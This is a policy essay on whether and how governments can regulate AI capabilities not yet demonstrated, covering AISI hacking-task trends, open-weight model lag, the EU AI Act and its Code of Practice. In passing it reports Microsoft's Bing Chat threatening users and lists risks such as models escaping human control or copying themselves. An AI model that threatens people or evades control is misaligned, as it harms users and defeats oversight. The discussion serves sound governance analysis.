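If legislators start work on a rule when models can complete two-hour hacking tasks, AISI's February estimate implies that the best models will complete tasks of nearly 12 hours a year later and about 69 hours two years later. A two-year delay is not unusual. One phase of the EU's AI Act, which dates from August 2024, took effect only in August 2026.

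These calculations are rough. AISI cautions that its curve is neither a prediction nor a law. The longest task in the set used to produce it takes 12 hours, so the institute could not have measured a 69-hour horizon. The choice of trend alone changes the two-year figure from 8 to 102. Completing longer tasks in a laboratory also doesn't translate directly into causing more damage outside it.

A more basic objection is that legislators can pass a rule before a capability is demonstrated, as long as they can name it, and have the rule take effect when a test reveals the capability. The delay that matters is then the time developers need to build safeguards, which may be much shorter than the time it takes to pass a law. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and its successor, Mythos 5, followed in June. In the system card for Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, Anthropic describes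 its safeguards against hacking as extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. This is Anthropic's own assessment, and the company may have started work on the safeguards well before April.

Everyone else may need longer. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, over 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. The company's policy is to publish the details of a flaw within 135 days of reporting it. On AISI's February estimate, the length of task that models can complete would almost double in that time.

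### Steps that nobody can undo

A company that runs a model on its own computers can add safeguards later or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". Weights can also leak. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, and within a week people had posted the weights on several websites.

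Regulators in effect have until the release of a similar open-weight model to act on a new capability. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry gives a similar figure in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In November, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks. If the lag stays at 4 to 7 months, a rule that takes effect a year after a capability is first demonstrated will come 5 to 8 months after anyone can download a similar model.

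Irreversibility is a good reason for checks before a company publishes weights, but a weaker reason to restrict a model that the company can still withdraw. A closed model can also contribute to permanent harm, but its developer can at least try to prevent a repeat. A rule that delayed every open release in case of an unknown danger would also delay known benefits, such as private hosting and some kinds of safety research.

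### The argument from complexity theory

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) makes the strongest recent case against waiting for better evidence, because it explains why that evidence may not be worth the wait. It treats AI models and their surroundings as complex systems, in which many parts interact and a small change can have very large effects. For instance, a power cut can bring down the internet, which can cause more power cuts.

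Kolt and colleagues' main analogy is a pandemic. Closing a border does the most good at the beginning, when people know least about the disease. By the time they have good data, closing it may be useless. Kolt and colleagues argue that when a risk spreads this way, the harm from delay multiplies, whereas the burdens of early precautions often just add up. Suppose that damage doubles every month and a precaution costs a fixed amount per month. Waiting six months for more evidence multiplies the damage by 64, while starting six months early costs six monthly payments.

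Kolt and colleagues argue that under any system of rules, regulators should be able to act early and on a large scale, which may require automated oversight where human inspectors can't keep up. They also want the rules to change as new information arrives, and regulators to accept less evidence before acting on a risk that could spread quickly. Regulators might, for example, tighten a safety standard on the interim results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Kolt and colleagues also criticise the EU's definition of systemic risk, which covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, for largely ignoring unpredictable cascades.

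This argument is persuasive for things that spread, such as Kolt and colleagues' example of a faulty trading tool that many firms use, which could do most of its damage before anyone understood the fault. It is less clear how far the argument applies to capabilities. A dangerous skill in an unreleased model is not spreading, and the pandemic analogy starts to fit only when many people can use or copy the model. Kolt and colleagues partly accept this, since they make the number of connections to other systems a central consideration and leave the exact thresholds to future work.

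Adaptable rules can also become weaker. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the October 2023 US executive order on AI, one of the frameworks they list as open to change.

### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a capability that sounds more like a real surprise. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies say that each of them, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws are mathematical, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies reported them to the US government and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public.

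OpenAI and Anthropic have not named the algorithms. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) reports that they also have not disclosed whether the findings weaken the assumptions behind those algorithms or break them completely.

Whether anyone had predicted this depends on how broadly one describes it. AISI and the two companies had already identified cryptography as a subject to test. AISI includes it in its standard hacking tasks, and the companies state that they test their models' cryptographic capabilities before release. But such exercises usually involve finding a mistake in how someone has used a cipher, which is very different from developing new mathematics. When Anderljung and colleagues discussed hacking in 2023, they were considering software flaws. A company can patch a faulty program, but if an algorithm's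 mathematics is weak, everyone who uses it may have to replace it.

Safety frameworks covered the subject less. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, from April, covers four risks under the company's framework: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned models, and the automation of research. Attacks on encryption are not among them, and the card covers hacking in a separate section. The companies are keeping the exact dates of their discoveries private. Their researchers may have set out to look for such weaknesses or started looking after a surprise.

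Cryptographers had, however, predicted a very similar harm from a different cause. They expected that a large enough quantum computer, if anyone built one, would break much of today's encryption, and the US standards agency NIST had already issued replacements to prevent this. The replacements use different mathematics and, according to the joint statement, are not affected by the new weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch to the new standards several years from now, but have moved the switch up to the first half of 2027.

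In separate research, Anthropic found theoretical weaknesses in two of the replacement algorithms. CyberScoop reports that the weaknesses are not serious enough for anyone to stop using the algorithms. Defenders were somewhat lucky, since more serious flaws would have left them without an obvious alternative.

The episode also raises the question of who must see a demonstration for it to count. The two companies had demonstrated the capability to themselves and then to the US government, but the public did not know about it. A duty triggered by a model's release would not yet have applied, and a regulator relying on published test scores would have had no reason to act.

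### Which capabilities fall through the gap

For demonstrated capabilities, the problem is missing or badly drafted rules. Knowing that Mythos Preview could write exploits, for example, did not require more foresight. Legislators can address this problem by requiring developers to report what they find in unreleased models and by attaching consequences to those findings.

Rules keyed to demonstrated capabilities leave a gap for latent ones. Developers can narrow it by testing with more attempts and larger computing budgets, and by running new tests on each checkpoint. They can't close it, because an attacker focused on one target can always devote more resources to it than a tester who has to cover thousands.

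When a capability is foreseen, much of the gap is avoidable delay. A legislator who read Anderljung and colleagues in 2023 could have drafted a rule on hacking that would take effect when a model completed a realistic simulated attack, and Mythos Preview would have triggered it in April 2026. But models went from no complete attacks to three in ten in a single release, so a rule with its threshold at the first success would have given developers no time to prepare. The threshold would have to be lower.

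Unforeseen capabilities are the hardest case, but neither event of 2026 is a clear example of one. Almost everyone had listed hacking as a danger, and the companies were testing for cryptography. Both events are good evidence for preparing earlier against dangers people have already named, but much weaker evidence for rules about dangers nobody has named. But companies mostly find the capabilities they look for, so the public record might look much the same even if their models had capabilities nobody had looked for.

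## Is it justified to regulate a danger that nobody has shown?

A government that prepares for a danger before anyone has shown it may guard against the wrong thing, or against something that never happens, while companies and their customers pay for the precautions. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", which arises because AI capabilities change quickly but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about the effects on society. Governments that act early may adopt rules that do no good or even do harm, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious damage.

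The dilemma is worst for capabilities that have not yet appeared. Researchers have solid evidence about some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, but for future capabilities Bengio and colleagues had to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They make no policy recommendations. They considered only evidence published before December 2025, which excludes anything learned from Claude Mythos Preview, announced by Anthropic about four months later.

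### A precaution that costs 1 and a harm of 100

Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a harm of $100 billion. It is worth its cost only if the probability of the harm is above 1 per cent. At 0.5 per cent, it avoids an expected loss of $0.5 billion, half its cost, while at 2 per cent it avoids an expected loss of $2 billion, twice its cost. Two people with these estimates should recommend opposite policies, but for a new kind of danger there is no record that could show which of them is right.

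More generally, the precaution pays if p is above

C / (e × H)

where C is its cost, H is the harm and e is the share of the risk that it removes. A precaution that works only half the time needs a probability above 2 per cent, so even the more worried of the two would be indifferent to it.

A precaution is justified at a lower probability of harm when the damage is irreversible. If society can repair the damage within a year, the harm may be 100. If it can't, and loses 100 a year for ten years, the harm is 1,000 and the threshold probability falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Both people should then want the precaution, even though they disagree about the odds.

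The chance to learn also changes the answer. Suppose that each estimate is equally likely to be right, that the risk and the cost of the precaution are spread evenly over two years, and that a study in the first year will reveal the true figure. The table gives each policy's total expected cost, including any harm.

| Policy | If the risk is 0.5% | If the risk is 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never take the precaution | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 |
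| Take it for both years | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Take it for a year, then decide | 0.75 | 1 | 0.875 |

The best policy on average is to take the precaution at once and drop it if the study is reassuring, but this works only if the government can drop it. If the rule would be permanent, acting at once and waiting a year are equally good on average, and waiting would be better if the precaution were slightly more expensive. So people who worry that bad rules are hard to repeal have a good point.

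Waiting has no such advantage if nobody does the study. The government would then run the risk for a year, learn nothing, and take the precaution anyway. The average loss would be about 1.13, more than the loss from acting at once.

### The demand for evidence first

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and argued that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects this and similar statements. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep the existing rules until researchers understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing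 computer systems.

In 2024, seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, took the more careful position that risks should meet a high standard of evidence if policymakers want to pursue "highly committal" policy. Their position allows inexpensive or temporary measures on weaker evidence, which fits the calculation above.

Casper and colleagues reply that demanding a lot of evidence first is itself a policy choice, and that it tends to neglect certain risks. Companies decide what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Unprecedented disasters also leave no evidence beforehand. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

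Companies even have a reason not to find out whether their systems are dangerous. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice telling firms not to put dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. Unless the law requires companies to record risks, a government may wait for evidence that nobody is producing.

Casper and colleagues separate two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, for instance by banning a use. Process regulation governs how developers work, for instance by requiring them to assess risks and report incidents. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner. They list 15 measures, including a register of advanced models, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.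 By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of these, and the UK and the US one each.

This is their best argument. Their comparison with the tobacco and oil industries, which called for more research to delay regulation, is less convincing. By 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and the tobacco industry was denying it. When no model has shown a capability, the evidence may not exist. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the seventeen researchers had industry ties that their article did not disclose, which is a reason to read the article carefully but doesn't make its argument wrong.

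The ozone layer is a closer parallel, taken from the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. Scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and their prediction led people to look for it.

After his veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. In their reply, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that evidence should include simulations, adversarial testing and comparisons with past cases, as well as observed harm. They write that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. This example is rather easy, because physicists can predict from theory what such a weapon will do, while nobody has a comparable theory of what a new AI model will be able to do. But it does show that there can be evidence of a danger before anyone has observed harm.

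Bommasani and colleagues recommend that companies publish more about their models, outsiders test those models, and developers or users report harmful incidents. Bommasani was also the first author of the 2024 article, so the two camps are closer than their rhetoric suggests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, likewise recommends that policymakers set up developer reporting to generate evidence. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

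Gathering evidence first could still take too long. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to begin with transparency laws and add binding rules once there is evidence to support them. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that Amodei also expects "powerful AI" within one or two years, which leaves governments little time for a second round of legislation. A legislature could avoid the second round by passing a restriction that takes effect when a test reveals the capability, or by requiring a developer to produce the evidence before releasing a model. Either way, somebody has to decide in advance which findings would count, so both approaches work much better for foreseen capabilities.

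### Speculation without a stopping point

Once a government regulates dangers that nobody has shown, it is hard to see where it should stop. By the formula above, a harm of a million would justify the precaution at odds of one in a million, and nobody can rule out odds that small. An advocate can justify any precaution by imagining a larger disaster. Her opponent can argue against any precaution in the same way, by imagining that it delays a model that would have prevented a disaster.

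A partial answer is to ask for evidence of how the harm would come about, and to treat the possible harms of the precaution in the same way. The marginal-risk test, which Bommasani and colleagues also recommend, helps by comparing the risk with a model to the risk from existing tools. If a search engine already gives an attacker the same help, restricting a model prevents little, however terrible the attack would be. But the test works only when people know which harm they are comparing, so it can't limit rules about unforeseen capabilities.

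A related worry is that reporting duties will lead to heavier rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that if this happens, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. Their reply is fair, as long as legislators are equally willing to relax the rules when the reports are reassuring.

### Costs for developers and their competitors

Proving the absence of an unlikely danger can take a developer months that it could have spent on useful work. The burden is also greater for small companies. A large company can give the paperwork to an existing compliance team, while a start-up may have to hire its first lawyer. A rule meant to restrain the biggest developers can therefore end up protecting them from competition.

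Casper and colleagues answer that process rules are much less burdensome than bans, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already committed to some of the most demanding measures. This is a good reply about the burden on those three companies, but it hardly addresses the burden on their smaller competitors, which have made no such preparations.

A better answer is to exempt smaller developers, for example by applying the rules only above a certain training compute or cost. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that both are poor proxies for risk. They argue that when a threshold only triggers a duty to register a model, the worst result is that some companies fill in forms unnecessarily. A badly set threshold matters more if the duty is burdensome or if a model below the threshold turns out to be dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues want regulators to be able to update both the thresholds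 and the metrics they are based on.

A rule can still harm smaller organisations that are exempt from it. Bengio and colleagues note that open-weight models are especially useful to people with fewer resources. If the rule stops a large company from publishing its model's weights, those people lose a model they could have used.

### Probabilities that nobody can check

In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. They conclude that governments should not act on such estimates. They are right that past data could not settle whether the probability is 0.5 or 2 per cent, which makes this uncertainty rather than risk in Knight's terms.

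However, this doesn't favour doing nothing. If nobody can show whether the probability is above or below 1 per cent, a government that takes no precaution is assuming without proof that it is below. The government can instead look for a policy that does tolerably well whichever estimate is right. In the table, taking the precaution for a year and then deciding leads to a loss of at most 1, compared with up to 2 for never taking it and up to 1.5 for waiting a year.

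The objection is also much stronger for some dangers than for others. AISI has several years of test results on hacking, which support at least a rough forecast. No similar results exist for a model escaping human control, or for a capability that nobody has thought of. A duty to test models and report the results is easier to defend in those cases, because it can be worthwhile across a wide range of probabilities.

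### Law and emergent properties

Thibault Schrepel's *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025) argues that emergent properties cannot be predicted and that legislators should stop trying to write rules that will last. His best example is the AI Act, whose drafters had to add a chapter on general-purpose models partway through.

Schrepel checked how well eight EU digital laws from 2022 to 2024 could adapt to surprises. About three-quarters require someone to collect data on the law's effects, but only one requires real-time monitoring, and only of very large online platforms. Only the European Commission can start a revision of any of the eight. He proposes keeping basic principles in the main law and moving technical details into rules that officials can change quickly. Regulators would monitor AI systems continuously, and national authorities, technical bodies and civil society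 groups could also trigger a review.

This is a strong case against relying on a fixed list of dangers, but regulation can still cover unforeseen capabilities, as Schrepel's own proposals would. Legislators can require developers to report surprises without guessing what they will be. Schrepel also overstates how unpredictable AI is, since researchers named hacking as a danger years before Mythos Preview. Rules that change quickly are harder for companies to plan around, so it makes sense to reserve them for details that go out of date.

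### Resilience instead of limits on models

The objection with the most practical appeal is that governments should spend less effort guessing what models will do and more preparing society to cope. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They accept that AI will be transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that don't depend on aligning every model or stopping models from spreading.

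Resilience has an advantage against unforeseen capabilities because a defence can work even when its builders were worried about something else. A hospital that can run on paper records for a week will cope better with a cyberattack, whatever method the attacker used. The replacement encryption standards were designed to resist quantum computers, but they also protect against the weaknesses announced in December 2026.

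The same episode shows the limits of this approach. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which had early warning, have not finished switching to the standards, and other organisations can hurry only if someone tells them why they should. Kapoor and colleagues also argue that AI will change society no faster than people and organisations can adapt. That may well be true of hospitals and law firms, which have to reorganise to use a new model, but a criminal can use one without doing so.

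Resilience also shifts the cost from the developer and its customers, who bear most of it when a model is limited, to organizations such as hospitals, banks and water companies, which have to prepare for whatever the model can do. Some harms, such as a pandemic caused by an engineered virus, are also too large to absorb.

Kapoor and colleagues favour a broad range of defences and plan regular open-ended tests of AI agents to get early warnings, so they don't treat resilience as a complete substitute. Bengio and colleagues argue that another reason for resilience is that other safeguards will probably fail to prevent some incidents. The two approaches also help each other, because defenders can prepare sooner if developers have to report what their models can do.

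### The legal limit in Europe

Under the precautionary principle, EU authorities may act against a possible danger while scientists are still unsure whether it is real. European courts have had to decide how much evidence the authorities need. The leading case on the principle's limits, Pfizer Animal Health v Council (T-13/99), is about animal feed.

For many years farmers had added small doses of antibiotics to feed to make animals grow faster. Many scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to humans, so that related medicines would stop working. In December 1998 the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, banned four of the antibiotics, although nobody had proved the link. Pfizer, the world's only producer of one of them, virginiamycin, went to court and accused the EU institutions of pursuing an unrealistic "zero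 risk" policy (Times Higher Education, *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives*, 2002).

Pfizer had a reasonable case against the ban. *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) reports that the EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had raised the alarm. Danish doctors were not yet using the related medicines. The court nevertheless upheld the ban in September 2002. It held that authorities can act without conclusive evidence and before harm occurs, since waiting would defeat the purpose of the precautionary principle. They can depart from their scientific advisers' opinion if they give reasons of a comparable scientific standard. The court also gave weight to the fact that antibiotic resistance is virtually irreversible.

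But the judges also held that a preventive measure can't rest on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the Court of First Instance's twin judgment from the same day, they added that the available scientific data must adequately support the existence of the risk, even if the data don't prove it. Authorities may not demand zero risk, because nobody can prove that an additive will never cause harm. They have to decide what level of risk is unacceptable, and they can consider how severe the harm would be and whether it could be reversed. This is close to the calculation with the precaution that costs 1, except that the judges require some evidence for the probability before a large harm can justify a measure.

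Two details of the cases matter for AI. The Council described its ban as an interim measure that it could reconsider after further research, much like the one-year precaution in the table. The Council had also never asked its committee about Alpharma's product, bacitracin zinc, but the court still accepted the ban because the Council had evidence about other antibiotics of the same class.

These judgments concern health and farming, so they apply to AI models only by analogy. The court also left the institutions wide discretion and looked only for manifest errors, so a company challenging an AI rule on these grounds would find it hard to win. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, sees the principle behind the Act's bans on practices such as social scoring, and a recital of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models also invokes it.

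### Where each kind of capability falls

Regulating a demonstrated capability can be justified because the test that revealed it supplies the data. The harm may still be uncertain, as it is with Mythos Preview's chances of successfully attacking a well-defended network, but the Pfizer judgment allows authorities to act despite that uncertainty.

Whether it is justified to regulate a latent capability depends on why anyone suspects that a model has it. If the model completes most of the steps in an attack, or a closely related model completes all of them, a regulator has data that point to a real risk. The bacitracin zinc ruling supports reasoning from one member of a group to another. But a regulator could not rely only on the fact that tests never prove a capability absent, because that is true of every model, however weak. A rule with no other basis would amount to demanding zero risk.

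Evidence supports some foreseen capabilities but not others. A paragraph in a risk document about an attack that spreads from bank to bank would be conjecture on its own, because naming a danger is not evidence for it. It would carry much more weight if models could already perform several of the steps and were improving at the others. This also gives regulators a legal reason to have the separate steps tested as soon as someone names the danger.

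A restriction aimed at unforeseen capabilities would probably fail the court's test. The court said a risk assessment includes identifying the hazard, and nobody can identify a hazard they have not conceived of. It also required some probability of the particular harm that a measure is meant to prevent. A regulator could point out that AI models have often surprised their developers, and could even use Schipper's rule to estimate the chance of another surprise, but that would not give the probability of a particular harm, because a new capability may be harmless. A ban on training larger models because something unknown might appear would therefore be hard to defend.

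It is easier to justify a duty on developers to look for unexpected capabilities, report them and keep the means to withdraw a model. Such a duty responds to the documented fact that developers don't know everything their models can do, and it leaves them free to build and sell the models. It could still be disproportionate if the search were very expensive, since EU law requires authorities to choose the least onerous measure that achieves their aim.

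## Does the EU's AI Act cover capabilities not yet demonstrated?

The EU's AI Act already requires companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including some that nobody has observed. Most of the details of how to do this are in a voluntary code of practice from 2025, whose signatories agree to look for unexpected behaviour and to plan for levels of capability that their models have not reached. Together, the Act and the code cover foreseen capabilities fairly well, but they cover unforeseen ones only if a search happens to find them. Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act applies at all to a model that is still in testing.

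### The wording of the Act

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as ones that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. Somebody must therefore have measured the leading models before anyone can compare a new one with them. But a new model can exceed those records with a level of skill nobody has seen before. For example, if the best model on record completes hacking tasks that take an expert 12 hours, a new model that completes 20-hour tasks qualifies. The definition works less well for a new kind of skill, such as working out passwords from the sound of typing, because there are no earlier results to compare it with.

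Hacker and colleagues read Article 3(65) as setting three conditions for a systemic risk. It must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread through the value chain, meaning the companies that build products on a model and their customers. The impact can come from a model's reach or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm, for instance to people's health, their rights, a country's security or society in general.

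In this definition, "reasonably foreseeable" describes the effects, not the capabilities. A developer might well foresee that its model could help criminals steal passwords without foreseeing that they would use a recorded call to do it. The definition doesn't make clear whether the developer must have been able to foresee the method as well as the theft. If foreseeing the theft is enough, the Act covers this method, but otherwise it may not.

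Recital 110 of the EU AI Act supports a broad reading. (Recitals explain an EU law's purpose but don't impose duties.) The recital lists risks that international approaches have identified "so far", such as help with weapons, offensive hacking and models that copy themselves. It also describes systemic risks as including, but not limited to, actual or reasonably foreseeable effects. Taken literally, that would include effects nobody could have foreseen, but the Act's binding definition is narrower.

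The EU AI Act's most forward-looking provision, which is also its crudest, is a compute threshold. *Article 51* (2024) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the figure that Anderljung and colleagues had suggested. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before they start training, so they can tell whether the presumption will apply before anyone has tested the model. The Commission can also designate other models using criteria listed in an annex, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

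Hacker and colleagues argue that advanced capabilities alone shouldn't put a model in the regulated class, because a model with near-perfect safeguards might pose no systemic risk. On their view, the model must also meet the definition of systemic risk. But then a developer would have to look for systemic risks only after somebody had found one. The EU AI Act avoids this problem because, under *Recital 111*, a model that meets the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risks. Its developer must therefore start looking for them unless it can persuade the Commission otherwise.

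In the same recital, the legislators accept that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release, which fairly describes latent capabilities. However, they count only the compute a developer uses to improve the model before deployment. If the developer later gives the model more computing time for each task, its capabilities can grow while its official compute total stays the same.

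| Provision | What it takes from the past | What it allows for in the future |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(64) | Capabilities that testers have recorded in leading models | Models that exceed the record |
| Article 3(65) | Actual effects | Reasonably foreseeable effects |
| Article 51 | A compute figure based on models of the early 2020s | Any model above the figure, tested or not |
| Recital 110 | Risks that experts have identified "so far" | Risks that are not on the list |
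| Recital 111 | Compute used before deployment | Capabilities that people discover in use |

### How the Code treats a danger on its list

Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta has not signed, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act and prove their compliance another way.

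One recital of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess, but it concludes only that developers should take account of trends in research and adoption when they identify risks. The substantive requirements are in the commitments that follow.

Suppose that the company in the earlier example has signed the Code and that its model is above the compute threshold. Signatories must always analyse four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The attack that the company's safety team had foreseen, which spreads from one bank to all the others, clearly belongs under cyber offence.

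The team first writes scenarios for the attack and tests the model. Under Measure 4.1, it must then define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. The team might set the lowest tier at writing an exploit for a known flaw, the next at breaking into one bank, and the highest at spreading to others without human help. The company's safety framework must also describe the safeguards that each tier would require, so the company has to decide in advance what it would do about an attack that no model can carry out.

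This is much better than waiting until after a successful test to think about safeguards. But the company chooses the tiers, and the Code requires only one that hasn't been reached. If the team skipped the middle tier, a model could go from writing simple exploits to attacking every bank without reaching a tier in between. Claude Mythos Preview's jump from no complete attacks to three in ten shows why the spacing between tiers matters.

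The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, safeguards that attackers get around, and improvements after the assessment. The Code gives no figure, but AISI's estimates suggest how large the margin might have to be. Suppose a company considers 10-hour hacking tasks unacceptable and expects its next full assessment in six months. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of tasks models can complete would grow 2.4-fold in that time, so the company should set its limit at about four hours. AISI's trend is for the best models available, and a single model might improve more slowly. But the calculation doesn't account for weak tests or broken safeguards, which would call for a larger margin.

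Under Measure 1.1, the company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on forecasts made with other developers, but it must state its assumptions and uncertainties. The AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) shouldn't rely on the dates, because some forecasts of AI capabilities have been badly wrong. The estimates are still useful, because a company that expects to reach a tier within a year can hardly argue that it had no reason to prepare. The AI Office can also compare old estimates with what happened and learn whose forecasts to trust.

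Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it can reasonably foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, it must act before going ahead, for instance by adding safeguards or restricting access. A signatory can therefore have to act on a forecast even though no test has shown the capability.

Before releasing a model, a signatory normally sends the AI Office a report containing much of this reasoning, including the conditions under which its argument for the model's safety would stop being true. The report also describes how the signatory plans to develop the model over the next six months and how future models may differ. It should include any scaling laws the signatory has found that suggest new ways to improve capabilities. The signatory must generally update the report at least every six months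 for its most capable models.

### Following a capability that is on nobody's list

The typing trick is a harder case, because nobody at the company has thought of it. The Code's categories help at first, because they are based on types of risk rather than techniques. Stealing passwords is a form of cyber offence, so the company has to analyse the general danger even if it doesn't know about this method.

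Developers could first miss the trick when they write the scenarios. Measure 2.2 calls for an "appropriate" number of scenarios and level of detail, and a team of programmers could write twenty careful ones about software without mentioning a microphone.

The team then has to gather information from outside the company. Measure 3.1 suggests literature reviews, interviews with experts, incident databases and forecasts of general trends, among other methods. This step is probably the best chance to catch the trick before release, since a good literature review might find an academic's earlier description of it. But the company decides which methods to use and how widely to search.

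Measure 3.2 requires open-ended testing to identify "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties", but the purpose is to improve the developer's understanding of a systemic risk it has already identified. The tests cover the modalities (such as text, images or sound) relevant to that risk. A team that thinks of hacking as a matter of text and code could therefore spend weeks on open-ended testing without giving the model any audio.

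The risk tiers will not help if they measure only exploits. The safety margin will not help either, because it adds room on the scale the team already uses. A company that halves its limit on hacking tasks has done nothing about passwords on recorded calls. Its timeline estimates are limited in the same way, because they forecast when the model will pass the tiers the company has defined.

After release, many more people can find what the team missed. Measure 3.5 requires developers to monitor for this, and the Code suggests using user feedback, rewards for reporting bugs, and searches of public forums and known malware. Developers must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similar to one already considered safe. Developers normally can't delay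 publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

Suppose one of them discovers the trick. The company must update its report if the discovery seriously undermines its argument that the model is safe, and it may have to restrict or withdraw the model. Other signatories also benefit, because they must consider relevant information about similar models and anything the AI Office passes on. They can then routinely consider a risk that one company hadn't expected. But a criminal may have made the discovery first, and withdrawing the model achieves little if the company has published the weights.

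A capability outside the four specified risks would be even easier to miss. For example, a model that could identify the author of almost any anonymous text would endanger whistleblowers and dissidents. The Code could cover this danger, since signatories must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, but the developer would have to notice it and decide that it is systemic. Hacker and colleagues doubt that companies will reliably consider risks such as discrimination under this requirement, because the Code concentrates on the four risks it names. There is even more reason for doubt when nobody has described the danger.

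### Defining danger by the most advanced models

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act makes uncertainty a permanent part of the law instead of resolving it. He calls the definition of high-impact capabilities recursive because it amounts to capabilities beyond those of current models. The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is also based on earlier models, and the Commission can revise it only after seeing how later ones turn out. Carey writes that such thresholds, though meant to be forward-looking, are "permanently anchored in the past". They also don't indicate which dangers the law is meant to prevent.

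The charge of circularity is only partly fair. A relative definition can work, as it does for world records. It is also useful for capabilities that have not yet appeared, because the leading model always qualifies, whatever it can do, and legislators don't have to name the capability first. But Carey is right that this only identifies which models are worth examining, not what a developer should look for in them.

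His other, more serious objection is that the Act leaves the content of systemic risk so open that the companies creating the risk largely define it, and they may favour dangers that engineers can measure. Carey was discussing drafts of the Code, which had moved fundamental rights to a secondary list. In the final version, three of the four specified risks are standard concerns of AI safety researchers, and the fourth, harmful manipulation, has only a limited connection to fundamental rights. An unfamiliar capability that is difficult to measure could easily be given low priority too.

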